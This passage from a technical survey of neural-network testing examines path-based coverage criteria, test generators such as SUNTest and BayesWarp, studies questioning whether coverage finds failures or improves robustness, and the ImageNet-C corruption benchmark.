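| Network and data | Share of each layer on the path | Predictions changed by masking the path | Predictions changed by masking the rest |
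|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 100% | 1.5% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 29.6% | 100% | 1.2% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 51.9% | 99.8% | 13.9% |

The last column is the more convincing evidence. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 still made the same prediction 98.5% of the time after losing almost 87% of the neurons in each layer. The near-total change from masking the path is harder to interpret because the experiment has no comparison with masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

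Paths are much less selective on ImageNet, where they include half of the neurons in each layer and still omit neurons that matter for about one prediction in seven. Raising α to 1 reduces that share to 0.2%, but the path then includes 98.8% of the neurons and can't distinguish one decision from another.

Masking everything outside the path also removes the neurons that count against the predicted class, so the prediction is less likely to change. At the seed of the two-input network, masking everything except h1 removes the faulty neuron, h3, and raises the margin from 0.10 to 0.20. An unchanged prediction therefore means the path is enough to produce the decision, but the other neurons may still be important, especially for inputs whose prediction a small perturbation could flip.

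Xie and colleagues also masked each path one fifth at a time, in order of relevance. The top fifth usually mattered most. Masking it changed 97.9% of predictions for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, while masking the bottom fifth changed 22.6%. But on the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, masking the top fifth changed only 9.1%, even though masking the whole path changed every prediction. Xie and colleagues conclude that all the neurons on that network's paths are important. Another explanation is that the neurons are interchangeable, so the other four fifths can make up for the masked fifth. In that case, a tester can infer little from a neuron's relevance about the effect of masking it.

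Paths differ between classes. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.9, the average similarity between two paths was 67% within a class and 32% across classes. Clustering showed that paths also differ within each class, with paths from different clusters of the same class only 32% similar. One cluster of handwritten 4s contained digits that look like 9s. Clustering had almost no effect on ImageNet, where paths in the same cluster were no more alike than paths in the same class.

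The merged paths also passed the masking test. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with seven clusters per class and β = 0.9, they contained 8.7% of each layer. Masking the paths changed every prediction, while masking the rest of each layer changed 4.9% of predictions.

### Whether path coverage responds to errors

Xie and colleagues avoided a weakness of DeepGauge's experiments by keeping the test set the same size. They took 1,000 ordinary test inputs and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with either natural inputs that the network misclassified or inputs produced by a PGD attack. They repeated this five times for each network.

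Both path scores generally rose as the share of errors grew, and they rose more steadily than the older criteria. The k-multisection score fell on three of the five networks when PGD inputs replaced ordinary ones, perhaps because attacked inputs vary less within the neurons' normal ranges. Likelihood-based surprise coverage didn't change on AlexNet. DeepImportance's criterion uses LRP to pick important neurons in a single layer and counts clusters of their activations. It was also less steady than the path scores.

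These results show only the direction of each change in coverage, because Xie and colleagues divided each criterion's change by the range of its changes before plotting it. A score that rises from 20.0% to 20.1% can therefore produce the same curve as one that rises from 20% to 40%. A tester can't tell from the curves whether an increase is large enough to notice in practice.

They also checked whether coverage is higher when the network's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Across test sets of 500 inputs, the structure-based score had an average correlation of 0.87 with this evenness. Part of this correlation comes from the formula itself, because each input can fill buckets only for its own predicted class. If a network with ten classes predicts the same class for every input, the score can't exceed 10%.

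Path coverage is slower to calculate than neuron coverage. For VGG16 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the structure-based score took 91 seconds, including 35 to extract paths, while neuron coverage took about two seconds. Processing the training data adds time, but only once.

### Turning a path into a perturbation

Like other coverage criteria, Neuron Path Coverage only scores inputs. Researchers have based rules for changing inputs on whole decision paths, descriptions of critical neurons, neurons associated with errors, and the parts of an image that most affect the decision.

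#### Aligning one path with another

*DeepCNP* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) generates tests by mutating an input until its decision path matches a different one. The tool builds decision paths from the distribution of neuron outputs on the training data, selects seed inputs that are easy to align with a target path, and mutates them towards it. The tester specifies the label of each mutation during the alignment. The goal is to exercise every decision path and produce errors in as many classes as possible. According to the abstract, the tool finds more defects and is more efficient than earlier tools, but the abstract gives no figures, budget or baselines.

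In the two-input network, whether path alignment finds an error depends on the target path. To align the seed with h2, the usual path for class B, the tool would have to push x2 above x1, where B is the right answer. Aligning the seed with h3 would shrink the gap between the inputs and raise their sum, which leads into the wedge of errors. Path alignment therefore still needs a perturbation budget or another check that the right answer has not changed.

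#### Describing critical neurons in words

Two neurons may respond to the same feature, such as a bird's crest. Switching from one to the other would change the decision path without changing which feature the network detects. In *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues try to avoid counting such changes. Their tool, NSGen, collects the 15 pictures that activate each neuron most strongly and uses a captioning model to describe what the highlighted regions have in common.

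For each seed and its mutated copy, NSGen finds the neuron that contributes most in each of five or ten selected layers. It measures contribution with *integrated gradients*, which add up the gradient along a straight line from a blank picture to the real one. For each picture, it then combines the predicted class and the neurons' descriptions in a sentence of the form "a photo of … with …". NSGen uses a language model to turn the two sentences into lists of numbers, which it compares. If their similarity is below a threshold, NSGen saves the mutated picture as a test and as a new seed. The threshold is the lower quartile of similarities in a sample of mutated training pictures, which is 0.81 for CIFAR-10.

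Mutations include blurring, rotation, brightness changes and artistic style transfer. The suggested limit in the pseudocode is 10,000 iterations or six hours. Huang and colleagues tested three network architectures on four image datasets and report finding 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than with the best of the twelve existing coverage criteria they compared.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the neuron descriptions. A flip changes the class name in the sentence, which lowers the similarity even if the same neurons remain critical. The guidance therefore partly rewards flips directly, unlike most coverage criteria.

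#### Targeting suspicious neurons

In *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues present SUNTest, a tool that looks for neurons that tend to be active when the network is wrong. The idea comes from a debugging technique that ranks lines of code by how often failing tests run them. SUNTest works on one layer near the output, so it doesn't trace a full decision path.

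SUNTest runs the training data through the network and counts, for each neuron, how often it is active on correctly and incorrectly classified inputs. A formula turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. One of the three formulas used, Ochiai, is

suspiciousness = (errors with the neuron active) / √(all errors × all inputs with the neuron active).

The scores depend on the activation threshold. If the two-input network's training data covered the square evenly, a threshold of 0 would give h1 and h3 the same score, 0.41, because both are active in every failure and on half of all inputs. SUNTest instead sets a threshold for each neuron by dividing its output range into 1,000 intervals and averaging the 100 most common. That gives about 0.05 for both neurons. Since h1 is often below 0.05 in the failures, its score drops to 0.31, while h3's rises to 0.43. SUNTest would then correctly identify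 h3 as the most suspicious neuron.

To generate tests, SUNTest mutates seeds with noise, blurring, rotation, shifts and changes in brightness. It keeps a mutated input for further mutation if that input raises the combined output of the suspicious neurons or differs more from the errors already found. It also makes more use of the types of mutation that have produced new kinds of error.

Guo and colleagues tested SUNTest on eight networks against RobOT and two tools guided by neuron coverage, DLFuzz and ADAPT. Each tool started from 200 seeds with at most five iterations per seed, which limits SUNTest to 1,000 flips. They repeated the comparison with six ways of choosing seeds. The table gives averages over the eight networks for two of these. A "type" is a distinct pair of right and wrong classes, such as a 3 misread as a 5.

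| Tool | Flips, random seeds | Flips, DeepGini seeds | Types, random seeds | Types, DeepGini seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNTest | 751 | 814 | 166 | 172 |
| DLFuzz | 593 | 944 | 123 | 156 |
| RobOT | 583 | 900 | 91 | 85 |
| ADAPT | 341 | 787 | 93 | 132 |

SUNTest found the most flips with random seeds. When DeepGini picked the seeds that the network was least certain about, SUNTest found fewer flips than DLFuzz and RobOT, and it came last of the four methods when they were ranked separately on each network. Switching to uncertain seeds gained DLFuzz an average of 351 flips, more than twice SUNTest's lead with random seeds, so the choice of seeds can matter more than the choice of neurons.

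SUNTest produced the most types of error with both sets of seeds. But it can rotate, shift and blur whole pictures, while the other tools make small changes to pixels along a gradient. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of targeting suspicious neurons from the benefit of a wider range of mutations.

#### Perturbing the regions that matter to a decision

Duan, Che and Yang apply the same principle to the input in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (June 2026). Their tool, BayesWarp, changes only the parts of a picture that most influence the prediction.

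It first computes a *saliency map*, which scores each pixel's influence, and keeps the top 10% of pixels. It draws boxes around connected groups of these pixels, merges boxes that overlap or lie close together, and limits the total area to 60% of the picture. It then lays a coarse grid over the boxed region and searches for one brightness change per grid cell, which leaves far fewer values to search over than there are pixels. The grid has 16 cells for ImageNet, four for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST.

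For each wrong class in turn, BayesWarp tries to raise

f = λ·p_t − (1 − λ)·p_o, where λ = p_t / (p_t + p_o).

Here p_t is the probability of the wrong class the search is targeting, and p_o is the probability of the original class. Duan and colleagues describe λ as an adaptive weight that first makes the search suppress the original class and later promote the target. But substituting λ into the formula gives (p_t² − p_o²)/(p_t + p_o), which equals p_t − p_o, so the weight cancels out and has no effect on the search.

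The search uses *Bayesian optimisation*. A statistical model fitted to the mutations tried so far predicts f for new ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. BayesWarp draws 32 candidates at a time and picks the one with the highest sum of predicted value and uncertainty. For instance, a candidate with a prediction of −0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.05 would be chosen over one with −0.02 and 0.01. This rule favours unfamiliar mutations as well as those that look promising.

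Duan and colleagues used 100 correctly classified seeds from each dataset and allowed 10,000 mutations per seed. The table shows their reported flip counts, rounded to the nearest ten, for the version of BayesWarp that averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the picture.

| Network and data | BayesWarp | ADAPT | SUNTest | NSGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 3,190 | 1,820 | 1,290 | – |
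| LeNet-5, MNIST | 3,830 | 1,540 | 1,650 | – |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 4,750 | – | 2,090 | 4,120 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5,260 | – | 1,980 | 4,090 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5,750 | 3,940 | – | 4,630 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5,600 | 2,840 | – | 4,390 |

BayesWarp flipped every seed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but fewer than half of the MNIST seeds. It leads NSGen by 15% to 29%, much less than it leads the other two. Duan and colleagues warn that some comparisons are only for reference, because they used the original papers' settings for tools that were hard to transfer.

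They also say that they count changes in prediction without checking whether the right answer has changed, so some of these flips may not be errors. BayesWarp keeps searching for the same wrong class after it has found a flip, which can produce many similar ones. It reaches about eight of the nine possible wrong classes on CIFAR-10, partly because it targets each class in turn.

Duan and colleagues removed one part of the tool at a time to see what each contributes. Letting the tool change the whole picture cut the number of flips by 40% to 53%, and replacing Bayesian optimisation with random sampling cut it by 95%. The second result needs independent confirmation, because the count without Bayesian optimisation is 5.0% of the full count, to within rounding, in all six networks. Six separate experiments would be very unlikely to give such identical ratios, and the paper doesn't explain them.

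BayesWarp's tests activated fewer neurons than the coverage-guided tools' tests. On VGG16, neuron coverage was 55% for BayesWarp and 69% for NSGen, even though BayesWarp found more flips. However, BayesWarp's tests activated more of the neurons rated as critical by a gradient-based measure, 33% compared with 16%. Duan and colleagues caution that this measure is related to the saliency maps that guide their tool, so it may favour BayesWarp.

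### Relevance and cause

All these methods assume that a high relevance, contribution or suspiciousness score identifies the neurons or pixels responsible for a decision. The two-input network shows how this assumption can fail. LRP divides up the score of the predicted class, so it leaves out neurons that affect only another class's score. At the seed, h3 has zero relevance because it doesn't feed the score for A, so the path omits it. Yet h3 causes every failure, and raising it from 0.10 to just over 0.20 with nothing else changed would make the network predict B. Dividing up the margin zA − zB instead would give h1 a relevance of 0.20 and h3 a relevance of −0.10, which would reveal the risk.

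The result also depends on how the tester measures influence. Duan and colleagues ran BayesWarp with three types of saliency map, and the number of flips on VGG16 ranged from about 4,220 to 4,750. The noise-averaged maps did best on the four smaller networks, but maps based on integrated gradients did best on ImageNet. Duan and colleagues describe the regions as heuristic approximations.

*Causality-aware coverage* is meant to count causal relations between neurons directly. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the criterion tests the connections in the network for statistical independence. It splits each neuron's output range into eight parts and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the combinations seen for two neurons differ from what chance would produce. Huang and colleagues report that NSGen outperforms it and eleven other criteria.

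Looking only at connected neurons avoids some obvious mistakes. In the two-input network, h1 and h2 are never active together, so they are strongly dependent, yet neither affects the other. But two connected neurons can vary together because both respond to the same part of the input, even if the connection between them is very weak. A simple test of independence can't distinguish this from one neuron strongly affecting the other.

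Testers with white-box access can take a more direct approach by altering a neuron and running the network again. Guo and colleagues did this with SUNTest's suspicious neurons, reversing the sign of the weights of the most suspicious 10%. On test sets in which 20% to 100% of the pictures had been attacked, the error rate fell by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

Much of that improvement came from the sets with the most attacked pictures. When every picture was attacked, the original networks were wrong at least 96.9% of the time, so almost any change to the weights was likely to help. When 20% of the pictures were attacked, the error rate fell by only 0.4 points on average and rose on two of the eight networks. SUNTest's choice of neurons did about one point better than those of two earlier methods. But this experiment did not include randomly chosen neurons, so it can't show how much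 of the improvement came from finding the neurons that caused the errors.

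## Whether coverage leads to more failures

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that raise coverage, which helps only if coverage has some connection to failures. The argument for that connection has three premises:

- *Variety*: a test set with higher coverage makes the network take more varied decisions.
- *Exposure*: a test set that exercises more varied decisions exposes more failures.
- *Guidance*: a generator that steers its perturbations by coverage finds more failures than the same effort would find without it.

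Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, the two-input network misclassifies only about one in twelve of a thousand points spread evenly over its square, even though these points are about as varied as its inputs can be. It misclassifies all of a thousand points from the wedge, which vary very little.

Researchers began to check these premises independently in 2019, and Guo and colleagues count 19 empirical studies of coverage by May 2025.

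### Whether coverage measures variety

Most of those studies used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The six models were BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, which encode text; GPT-2 and LLaMA, which generate text one piece at a time; and T5, which does both. The largest has seven billion parameters and the newest dates from 2023, so all six are small and old by current standards. The models performed four classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and two generation tasks, translation and summarisation.

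A transformer processes a text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, so each neuron has one output per token. Ren and colleagues averaged these outputs over the whole text. Averaging keeps the calculation manageable but could hide a change that affects only a few words.

They measured neuron coverage with three thresholds, k-multisection coverage with three numbers of sections, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage. That makes 11 settings, or 33 cases across the three models with the most detailed results (BERT, Llama 2 and T5). They left out Neuron Path Coverage because it needs a relevance calculation that they consider impractical for testing, so the study provides no evidence about decision paths.

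Ren and colleagues compared three sets of texts to find out whether coverage reflects variety. The first contained 5,000 different texts. The other two, one larger than the other, each contained a small sample of those texts plus many slightly altered copies. Ren and colleagues argued that coverage should be highest for the different texts, lower for the larger set with copies, and lowest for the smaller one. Coverage followed this order in 26 of the 33 cases on the classification tasks.

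How a criterion ranks the two sets of copies is a questionable test of that criterion. A criterion that counts activated neurons usually rises when the tester adds texts of any kind. NLC measures spread, so it need not rise, and adding near-copies does not clearly make a set more varied. Comparing the different texts with the larger set of copies is more informative. In the paper's figures, the different texts scored higher in 30 of the 33 cases, although there were fewer of them. For Llama 2, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the different texts and 36.2% for the copies.

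In the second experiment, Ren and colleagues compared the coverage of 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of the 33 cases. The two-class set had higher coverage than the one-class set of the same size in 31 cases and tied with it in the other two. Both ties were for BERT with low activation thresholds, when almost every neuron was already active.

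Evidence from image networks is similar. According to Guo and colleagues, Ming Yan and colleagues (2024) found that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rise with the number of classes in a test set, particularly when there are few classes. Boundary coverage showed only a limited correlation, but it ranked every case correctly in the transformer study. The result therefore seems to depend on the network and the data.

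Defenders of coverage can therefore argue that it measures the diversity of a test set even if it doesn't find errors. This supports the variety premise but neither of the others. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a balanced set of texts when a team can label only a few. But a tester who wants balanced classes could count the network's predictions for each class without access to its neurons. Coverage might be better for finding near-copies, but Ren and colleagues didn't compare it with simpler measures, such as the distance between texts.

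### Whether errors raise coverage

Adding adversarial inputs to a test set raised coverage in early experiments, which seemed to support the premise that higher coverage exposes more failures. Guo and colleagues list nine studies that enlarged a test set with error-causing inputs, and five that kept its size fixed.

An adversarial input added to a test set is an extra input, it has been perturbed, and the network misclassifies it. The first two properties may raise coverage on their own, as a harmless perturbation did in the two-input network. Keeping the test set the same size removes the effect of extra inputs. To remove the effect of the perturbation too, the experimenter needs perturbed inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

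Li and colleagues raised this kind of objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). As Guo and colleagues summarise it, they attributed the success of high-coverage test sets largely to the adversarial way the tools generated inputs. On natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the share of inputs misclassified. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that helps to explain this: adversarial examples occur throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. If so, an input that reaches a new region is no more likely to be misclassified than one that stays in a region already covered.

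Ren and colleagues ran the experiment with the missing control. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They then made two sets of altered copies, each with 5,000 texts:

- For the *error set*, three standard attacks changed letters or words until the prediction flipped.
- For the *noise set*, random changes of the same kinds left the prediction as it was.

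In one question, for instance, changing "How" to "Htow" left the prediction the same, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it. They added each set to the original texts in turn and measured how much coverage rose. The table shows the increases for the text-generating models, in percentage points.

| Criterion | Increase from the noise set | Increase from the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
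| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The error set raised boundary coverage by 22.1 points, but the noise set, which contains altered texts that caused no errors, raised it by 21.6 points. The increase is therefore not strong evidence that the criterion detects errors. Over all criteria and types of model, the noise set produced about 95% of the increase that the error set did.

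Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32 percentage points in their main finding and 0.28 in another passage, but the figures in their table average 0.23. All three are tiny, although the difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 comparisons. It may also come from the number of edits rather than from the errors, because the attacks kept editing a text until the prediction flipped, and Ren and colleagues don't say whether the noise set contained as many edits per text.

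NLC showed both weaknesses its critics describe. Adding either set of inputs lowered the original version's score. The other version, NLC+, skips inputs that would lower the score, but its result depends on the order of the inputs. Neither version responded significantly more to errors than to noise.

Defenders can answer that these criteria are too crude, and there is some evidence that finer ones, or ones based on decisions, do better. Ming Yan and colleagues kept the size of the test set fixed and varied the share of adversarial inputs. Guo and colleagues report that Surprise Coverage rose with that share, while criteria based on neuron outputs did not. Neuron Path Coverage also rose more steadily than older criteria in its creators' experiments with fixed-size test sets. In the table above, causality-aware coverage rose six times as much for errors as for noise, although both increases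 were under one percentage point.

If these results hold up, they support the exposure premise for those particular criteria. The experiments with adversarial inputs are inconclusive because adversarial inputs, unlike the ordinary inputs they replace, are perturbed, and any unusual perturbation might raise surprise. Results for natural errors avoid this problem, and Guo and colleagues report that Surprise Coverage was also a better indicator of natural errors than neuron-based criteria.

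But Surprise Coverage, which followed errors, had only a limited correlation with class diversity in the experiments of Ming Yan and colleagues. Neuron coverage followed variety but not errors. The argument for coverage requires one criterion that follows both. Causality-aware coverage did in the transformer study, where it also ranked all the sets correctly for variety, but its values were so low (under 4%) that small differences could be hard to use in practice.

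Other studies give further reasons for caution. Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues that counted violations of metamorphic relations instead of adversarial inputs. Some coverage criteria correlated with the number of violations, but the correlations changed with the relation, the data and the size of the test set. A 2020 study by Jahangirova and colleagues compared coverage with *mutation testing*, in which testers alter a program, or here a network, and check whether the tests reveal the change. Mutation testing was more sensitive to errors than neuron coverage or surprise.

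### Whether coverage guides a search to failures

A coverage criterion could be a poor way to judge a finished test set and still help a generator choose what to try next. The clearest test is to run the same generator with and without the coverage signal. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that report how many errors their generated inputs revealed, but only eight that examine the effect of coverage guidance. They conclude that this effect needs more research.

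In one of the first such tests, DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term turned on. Harel-Canada and colleagues got a similar result in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) when they extended PGD, the gradient attack, with a term that rewards neuron coverage. The term made PGD worse at generating adversarial examples, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022). Guo and colleagues add that raising coverage may also make the inputs less natural and the predictions less evenly spread over the classes.

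These results are not surprising for attacks that already follow a gradient towards an error, because any part of a step used to activate a new neuron cannot be used to raise the loss.

Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) compared the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter with the gradient attack PGD and found that PGD exposed more failures. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an additional dataset of satellite photographs, a larger network and a second gradient attack, FGSM. The gradient attacks again caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter (p < 0.001).

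They also checked whether DeepHunter's choice of image changes was limiting its results. One version could only change pixel values, for instance by adjusting contrast or adding noise, and another could only apply changes such as rotation, shifting and blurring. The two versions did not differ significantly in the misclassifications they caused (p = 0.45).

This is a good reason for a tester with white-box access to prefer gradients. It doesn't show whether coverage guidance helps, because a fuzzer that uses coverage could find fewer failures than PGD and still find more than an identical fuzzer that doesn't use it.

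Ren and colleagues came closer to that comparison in their last experiment. They generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 seed texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The unguided version applied these changes at random. The guided versions also put an altered text back into the pool for further changes if it raised coverage. The table shows the results for classification.

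| Guidance | Flips per 10,000 altered texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 |

The combined version raised the flip rate from 15.89% to 20.45%. The 4.56% in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points, equivalent to 29% more flips. The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of these results. Neuron coverage alone produced only 15 more flips than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

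The combined version found 230 more flips than boundary coverage did, which is hard to explain. Ren and colleagues suggest that the three criteria capture complementary aspects of the model's behaviour, but boundary coverage includes everything that strong activation coverage counts, so any input that raises strong activation coverage also raises boundary coverage. The combined version should therefore keep only inputs that boundary coverage or neuron coverage would have kept, and neuron coverage hardly helped on its own. Ren and colleagues don't report how much these counts vary between runs, so chance may account for some of the gap.

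The guided versions may also have had an advantage unrelated to coverage. They could change the same text repeatedly, whereas the unguided version apparently always started from the original texts. A text with more changes is more likely to flip the prediction. The printed algorithm doesn't limit how far a text can move from the original, so some of the changes may also have altered the right answer. A fairer control would put randomly chosen texts back into the pool as often as the guided versions do.

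The comparison also gives each version the same number of texts, not the same amount of time. At its flip rate, the unguided version would need about 12,900 texts instead of 10,000 to find 2,045 flips. Guidance therefore finds more flips in the same time only if measuring coverage adds less than 29% to the time per text. Ren and colleagues report 97 to 265 seconds for the guided versions but no time for the unguided one. With the older tools that Yuan and colleagues timed, an unguided fuzzer could have processed at least five times as many inputs as a guided one in the same time.

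The results for translation and summarisation follow the same pattern. Ren and colleagues measured the damage by the fall in BLEU, which scores how closely the output's wording matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.1% with random changes, by 7.6% to 7.9% with a single criterion, and by 10.7% with all three criteria combined. The combined version took over two hours.

Another defence of guidance is that coverage-guided tools find different failures from gradient attacks, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest. Retraining networks on gradient attacks made them significantly less accurate on DeepHunter's inputs (p = 0.024). It protected them no better against the version of DeepHunter that changes only pixel values. Retraining on DeepHunter's inputs did not repair the failures that gradient attacks found either. The RobOT paper had already reported a similar gap between gradient attacks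 and coverage-guided tools.

This supports a weaker form of the guidance premise, that coverage leads to different failures rather than more of them. Testing that claim would still require running DeepHunter with its coverage signal turned off. DeepHunter makes random changes to brightness or contrast that a gradient attack with a small budget would never make, and its failures may differ because of those changes rather than coverage.

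### Whether coverage makes networks more robust

Testers often also hope that retraining a network on high-coverage tests will make it more robust. Retraining could fail to do this even if all three premises were true, because a network that has learned from some failures may still have others.

Dong and colleagues studied this question using more than 6,100 hours of computing on graphics processors. They trained 25 image networks, 14 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10. They attacked each network in three ways, including FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and retrained it separately on the inputs each attack produced. This gave them 100 networks, counting the originals. For each one they calculated eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness, the *CLEVER score* and the *Lipschitz constant*. The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the size of the smallest input change that flips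 the network's answer. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in the input can change the output.

They compared the rankings with *Kendall's τ*. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with higher coverage is also the more robust one. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (all pairs).

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage would be less robust in about 64% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

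This part of the study provides little evidence about the value of high-coverage tests. Dong and colleagues used the same test set for every network trained on the same data, so the differences in coverage came from the networks rather than the tests. A large network may have many neurons that ordinary pictures never activate, which would lower its coverage regardless of its robustness.

In their second, more relevant analysis, they measured how much the adversarial inputs raised coverage and how much the network's robustness changed after retraining on inputs from the same attack. They found no correlation between the two for any criterion except top-k coverage, where larger increases in coverage went with smaller gains in the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. The best predictors of robustness gains on CIFAR-10 were measures of how well the retrained network preserved the original's accuracy.

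Dong and colleagues cautiously suggest that this is because retraining can change the whole network, making it practically a new one.

Shenao Yan and colleagues varied the tests instead. As Yang and colleagues describe the procedure, Yan's team split the training data into parts and used DeepHunter to alter the pictures in each part. They kept the altered pictures that the original network misclassified and that raised its coverage, then added them to the training data one part at a time to produce a series of training sets with increasing coverage. They retrained the original network on each set and measured the quality of each retrained network, mostly by its response to adversarial inputs.

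None of the quality measures rose or fell steadily as coverage increased, and Yang and colleagues found the same when they repeated the experiment. A steady rise or fall is a strict standard, though, because a measure that generally improved but dipped once would not meet it.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a more direct experiment. After each round of retraining, they generated new tests for the updated network instead of the original one, as a development team would. In one version they retrained only on misclassified pictures that raised coverage, and in the other only on misclassified pictures that did not. If coverage made a test more valuable, the first version should have produced better networks. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures of quality, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. They report only the p-values, not the size of the differences,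 so a modest benefit remains possible.

The retrained networks were significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures than the originals (p = 0.002), whether the new training inputs came from DeepHunter or from gradient attacks.

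## Natural corruptions and combined perturbations

A test can be based on changes in brightness and contrast, like those DeepHunter makes, or on other effects that imitate real camera conditions, such as blur, noise, fog or a tilted view. These perturbations often exceed any usual ε. For example, shifting an image by one pixel can turn a black pixel white without changing what a person would call the object. Testers therefore usually replace the perturbation budget with a *severity level*, a numbered setting for the strength of the effect.

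### ImageNet-C and its error score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to natural corruptions. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the ImageNet validation images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (as in low light), shot (from the discrete nature of light), impulse (as from bit errors) |
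| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, the *corruption error* is

CE(c) = (E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

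The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019.

A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean pictures. Suppose AlexNet's average error under some corruption is 80%. A CE of 76.7% would then give ResNet-50 an error of 61.4%. The corruption would add 37.5 points to ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9%, and 36.5 points to AlexNet's clean error of 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error first. By that measure, robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets.

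The 2019 scores are now far out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision network with seven billion parameters, trained on unlabelled pictures, that scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C. The results table doesn't show whether this is an mCE or a plain error rate. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate can't make a score smaller, so the network misclassifies at most 19.6% of corrupted pictures on average, which is a lower error rate than ResNet-50 had on clean pictures.

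Accuracy on clean pictures is a poor guide to these scores. SigLIP 2, a network trained on pictures with captions, beats DINOv3 on clean ImageNet pictures by 89.1% to 88.4%, but scores a much worse 30.0 on ImageNet-C. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for models that answer questions about pictures, whose accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated across seven benchmarks. The ranking of such models also depends on the choice of score. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 49 types of corruption and finds that the Qwen models, which are already accurate on uncorrupted pictures, tend to have a lower, and so better, mCE. InternVL3.5 does better when the score measures how much of the benefit of seeing the picture each model loses.

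An average over corruptions also hides large differences between them. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests small vision transformers, modified to run faster, on a successor to ImageNet-C with ten new corruptions. At the highest severity, one model classified 70% of images correctly under Perlin noise, a cloudy random texture, but 19% under a pattern called inverse sparkles.

At the highest severity, the corruption may also hide the answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because it often obscures the object.

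Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in the test. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types, so a network trained on these 15 corruptions could score well and still fail on one outside the test.

Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability under much smaller changes. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score is the share of frames whose predicted class differs from that of the previous frame, again divided by AlexNet's result. For noise, each frame's prediction is instead compared with the prediction for the clean picture.

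### Driving scenes and steering angles

A network that steers a car outputs an angle instead of a class, so the tester has to decide how much the angle may change. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. Each network received images from a car's front camera and predicted a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side.

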